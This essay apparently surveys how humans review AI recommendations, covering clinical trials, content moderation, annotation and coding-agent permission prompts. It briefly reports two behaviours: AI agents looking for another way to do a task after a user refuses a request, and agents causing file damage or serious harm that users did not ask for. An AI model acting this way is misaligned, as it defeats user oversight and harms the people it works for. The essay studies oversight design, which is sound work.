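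Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it got nearly every exam-style case right, a prompt that merely led physicians to switch would also have raised their scores. But that doesn't easily explain why the shared-responsibility group, which also switched more often, did worse. According to the protocol, physicians in the prompted group saw the AI's confidence level, which might account for the difference. They could have used it to decide when to switch, without verifying anything.

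The trial session was also very short, at about ten minutes in total and at most a minute per case, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). Liu and Wu warn that the prompt could lose its effect as people tire of it. At best, the trial supports a well-timed prompt when physicians disagree with the AI. It offers no evidence about friction on agreement, because physicians who reached the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-5.2 faced no extra step.

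### Warning that the AI may be wrong

A warning can reach a reviewer who agrees with the AI, even if the reviewer hasn't recorded a judgment first. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial with physicians in Pakistan, tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

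Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a confidence rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three models' ratings. According to the registered design on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

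Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings might recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The score combines results for sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors. Physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the benefit.

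The planted errors probably made the warning models' job easier. Models can often spot a mistake inserted into a recommendation, but a mistake that a model makes itself may look right to other models too. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was in effect checking its own advice. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using models from different companies made errors less correlated but didn't remove the blind spot that models share. A traffic light could therefore do well in a trial with planted errors and still show green or orange for many of the mistakes that matter in practice.

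### When the warning is wrong

Warnings can make reviewers less careful about everything else. Suppose reviewers without warnings catch 40% of the AI's 80 errors, or 32. With warnings, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others, because they assume that anything not marked red is fine. If the warning system marks 60 of the 80 errors, reviewers catch 50. If it marks only 24, they catch about 25, fewer than without warnings. At these invented rates, the system has to mark about 43% of the errors for reviewers to catch as many as they would without it.

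False alarms cause a different problem. If the system that marks 60 errors red also marks a tenth of the 920 correct recommendations, reviewers see 152 red lights, 92 of them false. A reviewer who checks each one properly loses only time. But one who treats red as an instruction to override will reverse 92 correct recommendations to fix 60 errors. Others may learn to ignore red, as doctors have learned to ignore many medication alerts.

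The "normal" tag in the German breast-screening software works much like a green light. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag, about half as long as on unclassified ones. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with the AI software and 0.23 per 1,000 with other software. This difference is consistent with the tag making them less watchful. But it is based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose which software to use for each mammogram, so the tag may not have caused it.

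An organisation can limit the harm by having the software show a warning only when its recommendation is uncertain. Reviewers may still notice when a warning is absent, but they won't see an explicit assurance that the recommendation is right. The organisation should also test the warnings on errors the AI really made, because planted errors could make the warnings look more effective than they are.

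### Auditing agreements at random

An error that the reviewer, the AI and the warning system share may produce neither a disagreement nor a warning. The remaining option is to have somebody recheck cases that showed no sign of trouble. For the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the next table shows how many randomly chosen agreements an auditor would have to check, assuming the auditor always recognises an error.

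| | Independent errors | 40 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong agreements | 12 of 794 | 40 of 850 |
| Audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one | about 175 | about 60 |
| Average number of audits per error found | 66 | 21 |
| Audits to find half of the errors, on average | 397 | 425 |

A random audit is thus useful for detecting that shared errors exist, but it would miss most of them. Checking 200 agreements would turn up about three errors if mistakes were independent and about nine if 40 were shared, usually a large enough difference to tell the two situations apart. Finding every shared error would mean rechecking all 850 agreements.

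Finding a few errors can still lead to the rest if they have a common cause. Suppose an auditor finds two cases where the officer and the AI both read a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. The organisation can then search for every applicant who is paid fortnightly, without sampling more cases at random. This is more likely to work for shared errors than for independent ones, because when an officer and an AI get the same cases wrong, they often do so for the same reason.

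Auditors should judge each case before seeing the reviewer's or the AI's answer, because knowing that the two agreed gives them two opinions to anchor on. They may still miss the same errors that the reviewer and the AI missed. If they recognise only half of the errors they check, they would need about 120 audits instead of 60 to have the same chance of finding one of the 40 errors. For some of the sample, the organisation could gather evidence that wasn't in the file, for instance by phoning an employer to confirm an income.

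Audits can also change how reviewers behave before anyone finds an error. In the cost model, suppose the organisation audits 5% of acceptances, and a reviewer caught accepting a wrong recommendation loses 100 minutes, perhaps redoing a batch of cases. That adds an average of five minutes to L, the reviewer's loss from a wrong acceptance. At q = 0.1, the longest worthwhile check rises from 1 minute to 1.5, the same gain as from requiring a five-minute reason only for agreeing. Reviewers don't have to write anything, but they must believe the audits happen, and auditors must recognise the errors. Auditing overrides at the same rate and with the same penalty avoids giving reviewers a new incentive to override blindly.

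Some audits can focus on the agreements most likely to be wrong. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the GEMINI study, in which an AI selected some mammograms for an additional human reading after the usual two readers had finished. These extra readings found 11 more cancers. Four had already gone through arbitration, and the original readers had presumably agreed about the other seven. The AI could help find cancers the readers had missed because it hadn't taken part in the original decision. If an organisation's reviewers already work with an AI, it would need a different system to choose the cases, and the two systems could make the same mistakes. The organisation would therefore still need to draw part of the sample at random.

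## What does content moderation show about review at high volume?

Content moderators decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules. A benefits officer might handle 40 cases in a day, while a moderator can review 40 posts in about twelve minutes. At that pace, even a small extra step on each post adds up to a lot of staff time, and reviewers have only seconds to notice that the AI is wrong.

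### From flag to decision

In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues describe how platforms usually moderate content. Software scans posts for violations, and the platform immediately removes those flagged with high confidence, before a moderator sees them. Trained moderators judge the lower-confidence flags, along with posts that users report and appeals against the platform's decisions.

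Other platforms divide the work by type of harm. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that software applies six of Bluesky's nine main warning labels, including those for pornography and self-harm, while people apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long. Meta's is about 26,000, which would take well over an hour and a half to read, and moderators have to apply most of it from memory.

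Few posts break the rules, so even good moderation software raises many false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. Gemini 3.5, the most accurate model they tested on these posts, found about 18 of the 27 but also flagged about 15 harmless posts, so 45% of its flags were wrong. A moderator who accepted every flag would make many more mistakes than a doctor who accepted every suggestion from a good diagnostic model.

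Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 short texts. The moderators were told that every post had been reported as potentially harmful. A third of the posts had no further explanation, a third came with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as a "dehumanizing comparison". The moderators took an average of 18 seconds per post. On posts without an explanation, the fastest moderator averaged 6.6 seconds and the slowest 45.

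Naming the rule didn't affect speed, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Highlighting the words saved 1.34 seconds per post. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on harmless posts that came with an invented violation. This is encouraging, because each moderator judged 80 harmless posts in each format, enough to reveal a large effect. But every format said the post had been reported, so the experiment can't show how moderators would have judged it without a hint of a violation. The researchers also had to score the professional moderators against labels from crowdworkers, who may be less reliable than the moderators.

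There is little other evidence on professional moderators. Calabrese and colleagues point out that platforms publish how many violations they detect but not how well their moderators perform. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to be open about their use of automation and human oversight. But a platform can say that people and AI work together without revealing how often the people disagree with the AI. The Bluesky study measured how long each label took to appear and found a clear split between fast and slow ones. A delay suggests that a person was involved, but not that they examined the post carefully. The 18-second average comes from one company's experiment with English text, and decisions about video could take much longer.

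### What Article 20(6) requires

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets people complain to a platform about its moderation decisions, whether it removed their post or refused to remove one they reported. Under Article 20(6), the platform can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This requirement applies only to complaints, so software can still remove a post initially without anyone looking at it.

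A platform could argue that a manager who oversees an AI-run complaints queue is supervising its decisions. A stricter reading would require a person to examine each complaint. The paragraph doesn't set a minimum time per case or require the platform to hide the original decision from whoever reviews the complaint.

Article 20(5) requires the platform to send the complainant a reasoned decision, whether it upholds or reverses the original one. On paper, the platform must therefore justify agreeing as well as overriding. But the Article doesn't require the reviewer to write the reasons, so a template or a language model could supply them after a moderator clicks "Uphold".

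### How far do labels shift?

Researchers have better evidence on annotators, who label text for research or to train AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people labelling each excerpt. In the main experiment, the conversations were about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and some participants saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

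When five annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority applied only 40% of them. When the annotators could see the suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. An auditor who treated agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would have concluded that the work had improved.

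The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 with them, although the second group also had to rate the suggestions. Because the themes were open to interpretation, the experiment can't show whether the labels became more or less accurate. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been good ones people had overlooked.

Labels don't always shift this much. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) had annotators judge possible hate speech in posts that combined text and images. They agreed with each other about as much when they had a model's hints (κ = 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) as they did on a new set of 500 posts without hints (0.57). Agreement should have risen if everyone had copied the hints, but the hints covered the text and the image separately, so annotators had no final answer to copy. The study also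 didn't measure how often annotators agreed with the model.

When a correct answer does exist, showing people the AI's label doesn't necessarily help them find it. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) had 232 people judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and compared their answers with the majority view of a large pool of annotators. Every participant also saw how one demographic group in that pool had labelled the conversation.

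| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| An AI's prediction | 48.2% |
| Short notes on cues that the group's label had missed | 60.9% |

People given the AI's prediction did no better than chance, even though it was the most informative help available, so they evidently didn't just follow it. The notes worked better than the prediction, perhaps because they gave people something to look for in the conversation.

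Making overriding more work does seem to increase over-reliance. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' carbon emissions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. This supports a part of the cost model that the maze experiments did not test, although the study did not directly test the effect of making agreement more work. Bonus payments had no consistent effect, unlike in the maze experiments. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

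### The advert reviewers

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied reviewers at a company that generates video adverts with AI. These adverts can contain invented details, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. The company used models, which it calls judges, to look for faults, and five employees reviewed the judges' findings on 120 adverts containing 562 scenes. Reviewers had to give every finding a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Neither required a reason, but a thumbs up also filled in part of the review form, which made agreeing slightly easier.

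Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products. On a separate set of 120 scenes, labelled by people who hadn't seen the judge's output, only 26 of the judge's 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46. If that precision applied to the main review, reviewers would have accepted at least 29 wrong findings for every 100 the judge made.

It probably didn't apply to the main review, though. The judge flagged 70% of scenes there but only 47% in the separate set, so the main review probably had more faulty scenes, and a larger share of the judge's flags would have been right. If the judge caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates in both sets, about 84% of its flags in the main review were right, and reviewers who accepted 75% would have been slightly too sceptical. Agarwaal and colleagues had no blind labels for the main review and say they can't tell how much of the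 acceptance was over-trust.

They also had two reviewers examine 60 of the same adverts with the judges' findings hidden. These reviewers marked the product as wrong in an average of 26% of scenes, compared with 58% in the main review. One of them had taken part in the main review two weeks earlier and marked 57% of these scenes then, but only 19% with the findings hidden. Seeing the findings clearly changed what reviewers marked. It is harder to say whether it made the marks more accurate, because people may miss subtle faults until they are pointed out. The people who made the blind labels could have missed some too, in which case the judge's true precision is above 0.46.

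Reviewers rejected 153 of the software's 187 pronunciation flags, perhaps because a mispronounced word is easier to check than the position of a suitcase wheel.

Hiding the findings also made it easier for attention to fade. Without the findings, the reviewer who saw the adverts both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts but 12% in the last 20, while the median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings visible, this reviewer's marking rate stayed fairly steady. The other reviewer also sped up without the findings but marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. With only two reviewers, these results suggest that long sessions without findings are risky, but they can't reliably show how large the effect is.

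### Thirty seconds per agreement

Suppose a moderator spends five hours a day judging 1,000 flagged posts, at 18 seconds each, and agrees with the software on 900. Requiring a 30-second reason for each agreement would add seven and a half hours. To keep the working day the same length, the platform would have to cut each moderator's load to about 400 posts, so a platform with a million flagged posts a day would need about 2,500 moderators instead of 1,000. Calabrese and colleagues consider a saving of 1.34 seconds per post meaningful at this scale, and writing each reason would take about 22 times that long.

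Requiring a reason only for agreeing, or only for overriding, could also make it rational for moderators to stop reading the posts. Suppose 45% of flags are wrong, as with Gemini 3.5 on random Bluesky posts, and a moderator would give up one minute to avoid either kind of mistake. In the cost model, an 18-second check is worthwhile if both choices need a reason or neither does. If only overriding needs one, the average loss, measured in the moderator's time, is 27 seconds for agreeing without checking and 31.5 for checking. If only agreeing needs one, the average loss is 33 seconds for overriding without checking and 34.5 for checking.

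A platform could instead ask for a reason on a random 5% of agreements, without telling moderators in advance which ones. This would take about 22 minutes a day. Moderators would have some reason to read every post, since they might have to defend any decision, though nobody seems to have tested this on them. Tapping the words that break the rule might take five seconds instead of 30, and would be hard to do properly without reading the post. Doing this for all 900 agreements would still add an hour and a quarter a day.

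### Checks that suit a large queue

Hiding the AI's label adds relatively little work in moderation, because the moderator has to read the post anyway and can record a judgment with one click. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method in batches of more than 10,000 items, revealing a language model's answers only after annotators had given their own. An expert then reviewed a subset that focused on disagreements. The model found some examples that people had missed, so its answers were still useful after being hidden at first. On a platform, however, moderators can tell that a post was flagged because it is in the queue, as with the Home Office's tool, unless the queue also contains some unflagged posts.

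A second, blind reviewer gives the platform an independent check on the first. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two of them judged each post separately and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. A platform could estimate its own rate of wrongful labels by doing the same with a random sample of cases where its reviewers agreed with the AI.

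Planted items have known answers and look like ordinary work. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, each annotator got two, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed on the label. Annotators failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't. Planted items can show whether somebody is paying attention, but a platform can measure over-reliance only if it attaches wrong AI labels to some of them. Otherwise, a moderator who accepts every label will get a perfect score. Reviewing ten planted posts in a daily load of 1,000 takes three minutes. If all ten carry wrong labels each day and a moderator catches around 80% of them, the platform could estimate that moderator's catch rate to within about six percentage points after 20 days.

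Moderators sometimes disagree because the rule itself is unclear, and paying closer attention won't fix that. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which pairs of Reddit moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. The paper's system, also called Venire, learns from past decisions to predict how each member of a moderation team would vote on a case. If it predicts a split, it recommends a panel, which decides by majority vote. In one version, moderators can't see earlier votes until they have cast their own.

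In a simulation with a large set of toxicity ratings, Venire's decisions were nearly as consistent as those made by sending every case to a panel, though it sent only a third of them. For a rule from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, it had to send 60% to panels. Unlike a deviation threshold, Venire can choose cases before anyone has judged them. But it is designed to improve consistency, so it won't recommend a panel when it predicts that the whole team will agree, even if they would all be wrong. Moderators can also open a chart of its predictions for their colleagues' votes, which could influence the first vote even when the real votes are hidden.

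The next table shows the estimated extra staff time per 1,000 posts, assuming 18 seconds per judgment, 90% agreement with the AI and three-person panels. The estimate for adding a second reviewer assumes that the two people disagree on a fifth of posts.

| Design | Extra staff time |
|---|---|
| A 30-second reason for every agreement | 7.5 hours |
| A 30-second reason for 5% of agreements | 22 minutes |
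| AI label hidden at first, then a second look at mismatches | 30 minutes |
| Second blind reviewer for every post, third for disagreements | 6 hours |
| Panels for a third of posts | 3.3 hours |
| Panels for 60% of posts | 6 hours |
| Ten planted posts | 3 minutes |

Having a second reviewer check every post takes almost as much work as requiring written reasons for every agreement. But the second reviewer's independent judgment can expose mistakes, which a written reason can't do if it is just a stock phrase.

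### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who use AI agents to write software face a similar stream of decisions. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, it may ask for permission. Each request is a recommendation that the user can accept with a click. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Refusing a request might not stop the agent either, because agents look for another way to do the task.

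Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but this doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than prompts. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to ask for changes.

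To test attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why more than 80% missed the danger early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

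The content of approval prompts may be part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most show only the raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effects clear. Asking for a written reason wouldn't help a user who can't tell from the prompt what the command does.

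Anthropic responded by making Claude Code ask users less often. It reports that a sandbox, which confines the agent to a restricted part of the computer, cut the number of prompts by 84%. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot take a similar approach. In August 2026, Anthropic also made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment.

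Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their mode, so differences between users or their tasks could explain some of the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

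People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research finding that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which an approval rate wouldn't measure.

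## When does burdening agreement make decisions worse?

Reviewers also reject good advice, and making agreement harder will probably lead them to reject more of it. If the AI is more accurate than they are, these wrongful overrides can outnumber the errors that the extra work helps them catch. In the cost model's extreme case, a reviewer rejected every recommendation to avoid the form, but a much smaller increase in rejections can also make decisions worse.

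Suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, and requiring reviewers to justify agreement leads them to override x percentage points more of its wrong recommendations and y points more of its right ones. In yes-or-no cases, accuracy changes by qx − (1 − q)y percentage points, so it falls when x/y is less than (1 − q)/q.

| AI's error rate | Extra points of errors caught needed per extra point of good advice rejected |
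|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

When an AI is wrong 1% of the time, requiring reviewers to justify agreeing with it can lower accuracy even if it helps them catch another 20% of its errors. If the requirement also made them reject 0.3% more of its good advice, the losses would outweigh that gain. This assumes that accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, which is often untrue.

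### What people override without any push

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether sellers' asking prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts. Participants had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, but they did not have to give a reason for agreeing with the advice or overriding it.

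Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice (20.8 percentage points were correct advice and 9.7 were incorrect), so they were right about 64% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3.

Some participants saw more than the AI's verdict. The most detailed screen added separate verdicts based on the photos and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. Accuracy was higher with this screen (66.9%) than with the simplest one (61.8%), but only because people followed more of the advice, good and bad. They caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% versus 43.8%), and d′ hardly changed.

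This comparison gives some idea of what a burden on agreement might do. People with the plainest screen rejected 8.4 points more of the wrong advice than people with the richest, but also 9.6 points more of the right advice. The ratio of those two increases is 0.9, and with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, it would have to be at least 3 to keep accuracy from falling. A justification requirement that had the same effect would lower accuracy by about five points.

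This experiment didn't test a requirement to write a reason, which might make people think harder and could give a better ratio. Participants also received a fixed payment, so they lost nothing by guessing. But veterinary radiologists, who had much more expertise, also followed less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, when they had to answer first.

### Are people with AI better than AI alone?

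*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger body of research, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

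The result depended heavily on which one that was. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The paper illustrates this with two tasks from a single study, which used an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
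| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people fixed more of the AI's answers than they spoiled, by 17 points, but in the hotel task they spoiled more than they fixed, by 4 points. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The team's October 2026 update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier paper. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the studies and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

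The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The baseline is also slightly inflated, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to favour the one raised by chance. Still, the pattern has now appeared with two generations of technology. The update also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this result was exploratory. If it holds up, an organisation might gain more by dividing the work than by changing which decision reviewers must justify.

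### The argument for leaving doctors out

Some doctors now argue that human review will soon make medical care worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published in *JAMA* in August 2026, predicts that AI alone will do better than doctors with AI at five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing according to guidelines. If so, a design that prompts doctors to override the AI more often would take up their time and make care worse. The usual practice of requiring them to justify overriding would be closer to the right design.

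The article's evidence includes a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The gap seems to depend on how doctors and AI work together. In Everett and colleagues' trial, where the model compared its analysis with the physician's, physicians scored only two to five points below the AI. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

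epocrates points out that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. It also reports that one of the four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. On the other hand, the models in these studies are already out of date, so the AI's advantage on such tasks is probably larger by now.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and a co-author, Abe Baker-Butler, defend the argument in Wachter (2026) with a study of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned patients and recommended treatment, and physicians could see its recommendation before making their own. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses the results. In the 111 disagreements that involved a poor recommendation, the poor recommendation came from the physician 64% of the time and from the AI 36% of the time.

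Always following the AI would therefore have been better than always following the physician. But the physicians did better in about 40 of those cases, so an ideal reviewer would have kept some overrides. Most patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The experts judging the recommendations also knew which came from the AI.

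Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the article criticises, accepts that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" when somebody has already selected the relevant facts, but he doubts that this describes most of their work. Sumant Ranji objects that doing well on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The American Medical Association insists that doctors stay involved, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

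### Matching scrutiny to relative performance

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu take a position between these two, arguing that the amount of scrutiny should depend on relative performance. An organisation following this principle would ask for more checking where its reviewers do better than the AI, and less where they do worse.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses an imaginary hospital to explain why doctors may struggle to tell which of an AI's diagnoses are wrong. The AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors 80%. If diagnoses are yes-or-no and errors are unrelated, the doctors would disagree with the AI on 260 of 1,000 patients and be right about 80 of them. They could correct the AI in those 80 cases, but they would have to recognise which ones they were.

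Whether the AI or the reviewer is more accurate can also vary within one job. Imagine that 950 of 1,000 benefit claims are routine and 50 are unusual, perhaps because the applicant has several part-time jobs abroad. The AI gets 98% of the routine claims right and 60% of the unusual ones. The reviewer gets 90% of the routine claims right and 85% of the unusual ones. The AI alone would make 39 errors and the reviewer alone about 103. If the AI decided the routine claims and the reviewer the unusual ones, they would make about 27. Requiring a reason for every agreement would put 95% of the paperwork on cases where the reviewer is less accurate than the AI.

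This only works if somebody can identify the unusual claims in advance. The AI's confidence may help identify cases that need less scrutiny. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* found that radiologists were least accurate on the images that AI tools most confidently rated low-risk, because the radiologists flagged many of them as suspicious. So few of these images show disease that almost any mistake is a false alarm. Making radiologists justify agreeing that such an image is normal would probably lead to more unnecessary recalls.

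### When a block works too well

The clearest example of friction delaying care comes from a trial of prescribing software at two Philadelphia hospitals. The software applied a fixed rule and burdened clinicians who wanted to override it. The trial is therefore evidence about the effects of strong friction, but not about AI or about burdening agreement.

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe an alert that blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. To get past it, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to the alert or to the hospital's usual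 practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order far more often. They didn't re-enter it within ten minutes in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in which the other group would have seen an alert. The university's ethics board had been so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians.

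After six months, the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients with alerts. Two got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. The researchers didn't establish how much bleeding the alert prevented, so it may have done more good than harm overall.

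The trial's main measure couldn't have revealed the problem, because it counted every dropped order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. Requiring extra steps to agree is most dangerous when the AI recommends acting quickly. If it recommends starting an antibiotic immediately and the doctor agrees, a mandatory second signature delays treatment the doctor thinks is necessary.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing with alerts. But one study reported more infections after heart surgery when an alert encouraged surgeons to stop antibiotics sooner.

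### Habituation and time

Clinicians heeded Strom's alert most in the first three months and then steadily less, although they still dropped more orders than the other group at the end. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they encounter it.

The 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it three or four times each on average. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a day and agrees with the AI on 95% of them would have to justify agreeing 38 times a day.

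Requiring reasons also takes more time per extra error caught when the AI is more accurate. Suppose reviewers spend 83 hours writing reasons for 1,000 cases and catch another fifth of the AI's errors as a result. That is about four hours per extra error caught if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about 42 hours if it is wrong 1% of the time.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A defender of friction on agreement could reply that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an AI recommends sending emergency patients home and is wrong about one in 100. Accepting a wrong recommendation sends home somebody who is having a heart attack, while overriding a right one keeps a healthy person in overnight. If the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second, the required ratio falls from 99 to about 1. Friction that lowers average accuracy could then still be worthwhile.

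An AI that is accurate on average may still fail on cases unlike those in its training data, and a reviewer who notices something odd may be the only check on those failures. The meta-analyses provide little evidence about this because an experiment with a few dozen typical cases will rarely include such a failure. But this is a reason to burden agreement only if reviewers stay alert enough to notice, and writing dozens of routine reasons a day seems a poor way to keep them alert.

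Some reasons for human review have little to do with accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the result. In-Mind says that oversight can also make decisions more transparent and easier to contest. A written reason for agreeing also helps patients who appeal a refusal.

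These are good reasons to keep a record of some agreements, but few people appeal a decision that gave them what they asked for. Similarly, in the heart-attack example, the danger comes from sending the patient home, and it is just as great when the AI recommends admission and the doctor overrides it. A requirement to justify only agreement would not make the doctor justify that override.

### Putting the burden on the harmful outcome

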